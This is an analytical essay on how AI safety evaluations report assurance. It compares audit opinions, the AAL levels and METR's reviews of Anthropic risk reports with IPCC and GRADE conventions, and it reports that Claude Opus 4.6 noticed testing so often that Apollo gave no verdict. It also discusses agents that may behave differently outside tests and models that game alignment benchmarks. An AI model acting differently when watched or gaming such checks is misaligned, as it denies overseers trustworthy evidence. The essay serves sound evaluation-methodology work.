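A full audit provides reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence short of certainty. The auditor tests records and controls, confirms balances with banks and customers, and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the accounts give a true and fair view." A review provides only limited assurance. The accountant mostly questions management and looks for inconsistent figures, then states the conclusion negatively, reporting that nothing came to light to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

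An auditor who writes "We found nothing to suggest that the agent is unsafe" may have watched the agent for a month or only read the company's brochure. Accountants giving limited assurance use similar negative wording, which would be true even if they had hardly looked, so they generally have to summarise the work they did.

Readers need to know both the level of assurance and the type of opinion, because one doesn't determine the other. A limited review can also end in a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer.

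### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for audits of the most capable AI developers. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take from the company on trust:

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can address | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information the company provides. | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier developers |
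| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted. | A fuller range of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor has enough access to test the company's honesty. | The same range, and the auditor can rule out deception that would materially affect the result | Not yet feasible |

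Depending on the audit's scope and level, auditors' access could include the model's internal workings, the training process, governance records, interviews with staff and details of how the company divides its computing power. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share.

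Below AAL-4, the auditor can't rule out that the company has concealed something important. Every AI audit today is below that level, so they all have the same residual claim, that the company's records are honest and complete in the ways that matter. An auditor should list this claim even with no reason to suspect the company.

A company can do badly at AAL-2 or well at AAL-1, so a high level doesn't mean a good result. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion is valid, and to withdraw it automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

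### No formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

An outside auditor can lack evidence even when the developer cooperates. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. The model remarked so frequently on being tested that Apollo expected to learn little about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment.

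A financial auditor would call this a disclaimer of opinion. The gap was pervasive because when a model recognises tests, all the tests of its behaviour are in doubt. If Apollo had not given its reason, some readers might have assumed that it had found nothing wrong, and others that it had found something too serious to publish. Its explanation showed that the result was not evidence for either conclusion.

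The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion on them. No comparable rule applied to Anthropic, which released the model based on other evidence, including its own tests.

### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only that evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody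 had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

METR objected mainly to the survey of Anthropic's staff. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic's argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

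METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which is the same mistake as recording an unchecked criterion as passed. If the other 15 of the 16 employees all answered "no", excluding the missing answer raises the upper bound on the share of staff who would say "yes" only from about 17 to 18 percent. But Anthropic's conclusion relied on nobody having answered "yes", and the missing answer could have been a "yes".

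A reader of the public report would have struggled to find this error. METR says Anthropic had also given it non-public material, including the list of survey questions, details of follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs of faster research.

METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as Anthropic first submitted it and one that took account of expected corrections. It recommends the first to readers. If METR had published only the second, readers could have concluded that Anthropic's evidence had been in better order from the start.

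None of the four audit opinions fits this outcome, because all four concern only whether the accounts are right. METR in effect gave two opinions, a favourable one on the conclusion and an unfavourable one on the support for it. Someone deciding whether to use Opus 4.6 mainly needs the first, and someone deciding how much to trust Anthropic's next report needs the second.

### The October review

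METR's 20 October review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report was narrower. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

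This difference affects how long the conclusion will hold. If a model is safe because its training gave it good aims, its successor may be safe for the same reason, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument weakens with every improvement. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

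The reviewers attached a redaction statement describing Anthropic's control over the text. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, and none altered a conclusion.

This is reassuring about the review, but a review with no redactions can still depend on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had already left some examples out of the public version of its own report, and those examples led the reviewers to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

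A right of veto also makes a favourable review weaker evidence, even if the company never uses the veto on that review. Suppose auditors write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and companies block two of the critical ones. Readers then see six favourable reviews out of eight, or 75 percent instead of 60. A public register of every review that a company has agreed to would show that two are missing.

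### Just under a threshold

On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team more access, similar to an employee's. On 5 November METR published two documents based on deeper access. The shorter one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

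The disagreement was partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

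Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate. But as with OpenAI's label for GPT-5.3-Codex, readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to the threshold, which was a doubling. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, the report needs to give both the estimate and its uncertainty.

### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

The longer document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), addresses the acceleration itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free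 use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

METR's access was limited because Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. A financial auditor would treat this as a restriction imposed by management and give no opinion on the subject. METR likewise did not verify the division, and it disclosed that Anthropic had dropped the check.

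#### From benchmark scores to an estimate

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the later rate would be 1.9 times the earlier one.

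The actual result was also 1.9, but METR reported several other figures around it:

| Rate compared with the earlier period | What the figure represents |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | The main analysis of Anthropic's models |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The 95 percent confidence interval for that analysis |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The range of estimates under other analysis choices |
| 1.4 times | The estimate when models from all developers are included |
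| About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising | METR's overall judgment |

The confidence interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Those assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit. If an analyst places the hardest tasks further apart on the scale, recent gains on hard tasks look larger. Brinsa reports that, according to METR, most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

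The range across analysis choices starts at 1.1, or only 10 percent faster, but a reader who saw only the interval would conclude that progress had become at least 50 percent faster. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during the starting period, before October 2025, a return to its normal pace would also look like a speed-up.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding private data on recent internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The same data made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

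#### The judgment on top

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. They based this judgment on the benchmark analysis and on evidence that METR could not publish. METR also said that it would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz mislabels this range "CI", for confidence interval, although METR did not state how often such ranges would contain the true value in repeated samples. Auditors could prevent such mistakes by printing "judgment" beside the numbers.

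METR also had to judge what caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may speed up by less than that, because a researcher who can prepare an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

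AI's share of the increase in pace matters when a threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace has tripled and AI's share is the same, AI alone has raised it to 2.6 times the old rate. Whether the result exceeds two therefore depends on judgments about the overall change in pace and AI's share of it, and outsiders can't reproduce either judgment. The pace of progress on benchmarks may also differ from the pace of research as a whole, since well-specified tasks leave out decisions such as which experiment to try next.

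### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, though METR controlled the methods and conclusions. METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster.

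METR had reserved the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (the improvement in models that comes from better methods, given the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

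Readers can use such a table to judge each conclusion separately. They can examine the benchmark analysis and dispute its assumptions, but they have to take METR's word on whether the acceleration is likely to continue because they can't see the evidence about bottlenecks. If METR had only included a sentence at the top about redactions, readers wouldn't have known which findings were affected.

The table doesn't show how strong the hidden evidence is. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts might therefore have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

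That makes METR's independence more important. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These measures would help with conflicts of interest over jobs, but an auditor would still need the developer's permission to return unless a law required the audit.

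### Evidence or verdicts?

In September, before these reviews appeared, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argued against relying on auditors' verdicts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Many people at the time wanted outside evaluators to "verify" promises to slow down AI development or to "audit" compliance with safety policies. Cotra considers these roles valuable but thinks the talk of verifying and auditing is premature.

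An auditor can verify a claim only if evidence could clearly confirm or refute it and there is a method for testing it. Cotra argues that AI developers don't make structured, standardised claims of this kind. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. It is hard to justify a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. An auditor's verdict on such questions is mostly a judgment, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments whose basis is hidden.

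Financial auditors don't publish evidence such as bank letters and stock counts either, but this is a weaker objection to Cotra than it may seem. Readers of an audit report know which rules the auditor followed, and in many countries a regulator can inspect the auditor's files and punish poor work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Inspection works best when inspectors can compare the work with an accepted method. But no such method existed for the question METR was asked about Anthropic, and METR's own alternative methods produced answers from 1.1 to 2.9.

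Developers have serious reasons for secrecy. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that details about computing power and training, among others, are commercially sensitive. It prefers to give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The case for secrecy is particularly strong for research methods. If METR had explained exactly how Anthropic sped up its research, other developers could have copied the methods, and the report might have accelerated the development it warned about. Accepting secrecy can also help evaluators get access. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if METR could not otherwise have produced the report.

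The information that could speed up a rival's research also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, so an outsider can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on both grounds.

Cotra's argument is stronger for evidence that supports a conclusion than for evidence that explains how to build something. A developer could publish an estimate of algorithmic progress as a broad range without revealing the algorithms, or release the figures a year later, when they would be less useful to rivals. It could also let a second group of experts study the same material and publish its own answer before seeing METR's. If the two groups agreed, readers would have more reason to trust the result, and if they disagreed, readers would learn how much depended on judgment. None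 of this would be as good as publication, because both groups could make the same mistake.

#### The British request

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic to request the full text of the acceleration assessment. He gave the company until 4 December to supply it or explain the redactions, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

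On the day of the deadline, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused to provide the report or the omitted information, which White called highly commercially sensitive. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work" and described it as a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

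Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a second letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public but said this did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. White's stated reason, that disclosure could accelerate other developers, is a good argument against publication, but it applies to a confidential copy only if someone on the committee might leak it.

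With the full text, the committee could check whether the redactions match Anthropic's description of them and ask experts whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. The public would still not see that evidence, but it would have the opinion of a second body that Anthropic had not chosen.

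## How do readers and developers respond to each way of reporting?

Byrne's committee can ask experts what METR's findings mean, but most readers of a safety verdict have only its wording. Experiments on official statistics, climate forecasts and chatbots give some idea of how people interpret ranges, hedges and omissions. The format also influences developers, who decide which evidence to collect and publish and have most reason to collect the kind that makes their report look better.

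### Ranges and verbal hedges

A developer might leave out a range for fear that readers will trust the number less. This fear was the subject of five experiments with 5,780 people by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In one of them, 1,122 people read a short text containing a single statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate of 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence warning that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7:

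| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small differences between the first two rows were not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from 10,519 people who read COVID-19 statistics. A range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

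The remaining experiment ran on the BBC News website. Some readers of a real article saw a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent beside the unemployment rate of 3.9 percent. They considered the rate less certain than other readers did, but did not trust it or the statisticians significantly less.

These results don't show that readers of the verbal warning were wrong, because "somewhat higher or lower" could mean much more than the range in the unemployment text, which extended only about 5 percent either side of the estimate. In a safety report, readers of such a warning can't tell how much less they should trust the number.

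In another of the experiments, halving or doubling the width of a range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. The researchers suggest that people had no context for judging whether a range was wide. Someone who reads that the agent's failure rate is "between 0.5 and 13 percent" may therefore react much as they would to "between 0 and 1 percent". The company could provide context by adding that, over 10,000 tasks a year, the first range allows for up to 1,300 failures and the second for up to 100. Adding only the word "estimated" to a number did not make people see it as more uncertain, so "we estimate that the risk is low" probably conveys little more than "the risk is low".

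Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about a number and left doubts about the quality of the underlying evidence to future research. Criteria 7 and 8 of the agent case raise doubts about the evidence, so readers might respond to them differently.

### Words for probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives words such as "likely" fixed numerical meanings. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a test of these words that drew almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. People read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Some received the panel's table of definitions, and others saw the definition inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

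| Phrase | Panel's meaning | Estimates that matched, with a separate table | Estimates that matched, with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every country, people's estimates were closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Putting the numbers in the sentence helped most with the two extreme phrases, but most estimates still missed the stated range. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that one of the researchers thought people's opinions affected their answers, so some may have given their own view of the climate instead of what the panel meant.

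Budescu recommends always printing a range beside each phrase, and moving the boundaries between phrases to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new boundaries from the way Americans use the four phrases. About 40 percent of Australian and British estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26 percent for the official ranges. Part of this gain is automatic, because the official ranges for the extreme phrases are narrow and wider ranges include more estimates.

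Anthropic uses similar words in its August risk report, where much of the argument about unnoticed misalignment depends on the phrase "very unlikely". In the climate study, people gave that phrase a probability above 10 percent about five times out of six, even when they had a table of definitions. It would help readers if Anthropic printed the range it has in mind beside the phrase, or said that it has none.

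### Warnings, seals and summaries in AI

The closest experiments on AI tested chatbot warnings, quality seals and summary cards. None tested a capped verdict or a list of unchecked criteria, so they are only indirect evidence about evaluation reports.

Many chatbots carry the line "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with a set of cards that described particular risks and gave an example of each. The 500 American participants then read five scripted conversations about health. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 among people who saw only the standard line and 2.73 among those who saw the cards. Confidence about when to rely on a chatbot did not differ significantly between the two groups, averaging 3.97 with the line and 3.85 with the cards.

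The cards lowered trust more when they described risks specific to health. Explaining how language models produce errors had no clear further effect. People who knew more about AI were more confident in their decisions after reading the cards, so the same list of risks may help an engineer but only worry a customer. A residual claim should therefore come with advice on how to act on it. For example, "We have not established that the agent behaves the same outside tests" is more useful when followed by "so a person should keep approving its commands."

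A warning can also change what people think of a system without changing its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, those people trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it less objective, but they were about as sure of being in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship. The results do not rule out a small benefit, because the confidence interval for how much the banner reduced people's sense of being right extended to 0.19 standard deviations, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting.

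Telling people that a system has been certified or formally verified may also have little effect on their trust in it. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an adviser. Some read that an agency had certified their AI adviser, some that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences, and some read nothing about its quality. These descriptions had almost no effect on trust, which depended much more on whether the imagined investment succeeded or failed. A customer may similarly trust the coding agent because its first month went well, regardless of what the company has written about the proof for criterion 1.

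In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public received either a short card or a full report on an AI system's risks and benefits. People with the card worked faster and produced better answers, although some found it too simple for complex decisions. This supports putting the verdict and the unchecked criteria on one page, with the detailed evidence after it.

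### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The climate panel also rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these ratings it chooses one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. It normally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high. If the evidence is too poor to support a probability, the panel can report low confidence instead.

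The company could use the same separation for criterion 5. It could report its upper bound of 0.99 percent for tasks like the 300 in its sample. For ordinary work, it could write "low confidence that the same bound applies, because criteria 7 and 8 are unchecked".

The two scales are easy to confuse, since "very likely" and "high confidence" both sound like strong support. The likelihood scale also has no single statistical meaning, because the panel calculates likelihoods with both frequentist methods, such as confidence intervals, and Bayesian ones (Dethier 2023, *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*). Dethier concludes that the words express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim according to some method. The company should therefore name its method rather than translate a 95 percent interval into "very likely".

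### GRADE: lowering a rating for stated reasons

Medical researchers use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty about each effect of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from studies that only observe patients usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating, usually by one or two levels at a time, for any of five reasons, and explain each reduction. They can also raise it, for example when an effect is very large.

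The same reasons fit the claim that the agent runs destructive commands in at most 1 percent of ordinary tasks:

| Reason to lower the rating | Meaning in medicine | Possible problem in the agent case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The study had flaws in its design or conduct. | The script may miss some destructive commands. |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree without a good explanation. | A second sample might give a different result. |
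| Indirectness | The patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those of interest. | The tasks may not resemble real work, and the agent may behave differently outside tests. |
| Imprecision | The estimate is too uncertain to settle the decision. | With fewer runs, the upper bound would exceed 1 percent. |
| Publication bias | Researchers may not have published unfavourable studies. | The company may have run other tests and left them out. |

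If the evidence from the 300 runs starts at high certainty, a reviewer might write, "Low certainty, lowered two levels for indirectness because criteria 7 and 8 are unchecked." A summary table in a medical review typically lists the estimated effect, its confidence interval, the certainty rating and the reasons for that rating in one row.

Under GRADE, each serious problem lowers the rating further, so evidence with two gets a lower rating than evidence with one. A simple cap can give both the same grade. But guideline writers apply a kind of cap when they rate the evidence for a whole recommendation, because they take the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision.

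Two reviewers can disagree about how many levels to deduct, but the written reasons show where they disagree. A more serious limit for safety is that GRADE covers only what reviewers have listed, as an all-must-pass rule does. Criterion 9 therefore needs its own entry.

### What silence should tell a reader

Companies can also leave a result out. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument for why readers might learn it anyway. Suppose an outside team rates each developer's agent from 1 to 5 for its conduct outside tests, and all five ratings are equally common. Each developer chooses whether to publish its rating. The argument needs four premises:

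1. Every developer knows its rating, and readers know this.
2. Publishing is free, and nobody can publish a false rating.
3. Every developer wants readers to think its rating is high.
4. Readers work out what silence implies.

If nobody published, readers would assume the average rating, 3. Developers with a 4 or 5 would then gain by publishing. Once they do, the developers still silent have a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so those with a 3 also publish. The average among the silent falls to 1.5, and those with a 2 publish as well. Only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain, so every higher rating is published without any law requiring it, and readers can correctly take silence to mean the worst rating.

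Readers may not infer that an unreported result is unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this inference with a game in which a sender had private information and decided whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

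Suppose readers in the rating example treat silence as a 2.5. Developers with a 1 or a 2 then benefit from saying nothing, and readers overrate the silent agents by one point on average. Readers would learn from this mistake only if someone later told them the missing ratings, which rarely happens with unpublished safety tests. A column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". One way would be a standard form on which a developer must mark each test as "published", "not done" or "done but withheld".

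#### When good results stay hidden

**Publishing may have drawbacks for a developer.** Suppose they are as bad as losing 1.2 rating points. Developers with a 5 publish first, which lowers the average among silent developers to 2.5. Those with a 4 then publish, and the average falls to 2. A developer with a 3 would gain only one point by publishing, so it stays silent, and readers cannot distinguish it from one with a 1. The drawback could be the expense of an evaluation or, as Anthropic argued about METR's evidence, the help that publication would give to rivals.

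**The evidence may not exist.** Suppose 50 of 100 companies have tested criterion 8, half of those got bad results, and only the 25 with good results publish them. Of the 75 silent companies, 25 are hiding a bad result and 50 haven't run the test. A reader who assumes that every silent company is hiding a bad result will be wrong about two-thirds of them, although none of the 75 has shown that its agent is safe.

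No company can prove that it meets criterion 9, so the lack of proof does not help readers compare companies. Readers can ask for evidence that a company could provide, such as a record of who searched for further harms and for how long. A company's refusal to provide this evidence is more informative than its lack of proof.

**Omissions may be normal.** *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, benchmark and scoring method. Of these combinations, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported results. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which developers had filled in the section on bias, risks and limitations in only 17.4 percent of model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. When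 nearly all developers leave something out, readers can infer little about any one developer from a single omission.

### Rewarding what can be measured

Developers have to decide where to spend their effort. In 1991, Paul Milgrom and Bengt Holmström analysed a worker who divides attention between two tasks when the employer can measure only one. If time on one task leaves less for the other, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. When the employer needs both, a fixed salary can work better than the bonus. For example, a teacher paid for pupils' test scores may neglect skills that the test leaves out.

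Suppose the company's safety team will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and has no preference between tasks. It spends 20 hours on automated scans and 20 on criterion 8, investigating whether the agent behaves differently outside tests. The company then offers a bonus for each flaw that the team finds with a scanner and fixes. An hour of scanning now pays more than an hour on criterion 8. The team may work 45 hours instead of 40, but it spends all of them scanning and stops investigating criterion 8.

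This extreme result depends on the team caring only about pay and effort. Engineers who worry about safety would probably keep some time for criterion 8. Work on one task may also make the other easier. Better logs, for instance, could help with both, so a bonus for improving them might benefit the unmeasured task too.

The same reasoning predicts how companies would respond to customers who reward a better-looking report. These predictions come from theory, not from observed behaviour.

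If customers compare confidence intervals, the company has a reason to buy more runs. Increasing the number of clean runs from 300 to 3,000 lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.99 to 0.10 percent. Checking how well the tasks match real work would not lower the bound, and might raise it if the company then added harder tasks and the agent failed some. Customers could reduce this incentive by refusing to consider the interval until someone has checked the tasks against real work.

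A cap removes the reward for extra runs, since they cannot raise the grade while criteria 7 to 10 are unchecked. But resolving one of the four doesn't raise the grade either, so a company that can afford to investigate only one may not do so. Publishing the number of remaining caps, or allowing somewhat more freedom as each one is lifted, would give the company credit for partial progress. Companies can also optimize for any evidence that lifts a cap. For example, if staff drills lift the cap for criterion 10, managers may prepare people for the drills and neglect real alarms, which is one reason to keep the drills unannounced.

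A list of residual claims gives the company different incentives depending on how customers react to it. If they prefer short lists, the company has a reason to merge several specific doubts into a vague one, or to avoid looking for an eleventh criterion. Customers may even prefer a rival that lists nothing, which was probably part of the appeal of accessiBe's compliance claim. If they ignore the list, as the people who approved the Nimrod safety case ignored its open hazards, the company gains nothing by investigating the entries. An outside body could set a minimum list for all coding agents, so that a missing entry would be obvious and a longer list would not by itself look worse.

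Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also suggests splitting the work between two teams. The company could pay one team according to what its scans find, and pay the other a fixed salary to assess criteria 7 to 10. The second team would then lose no pay by spending a month on a question that no program can score.
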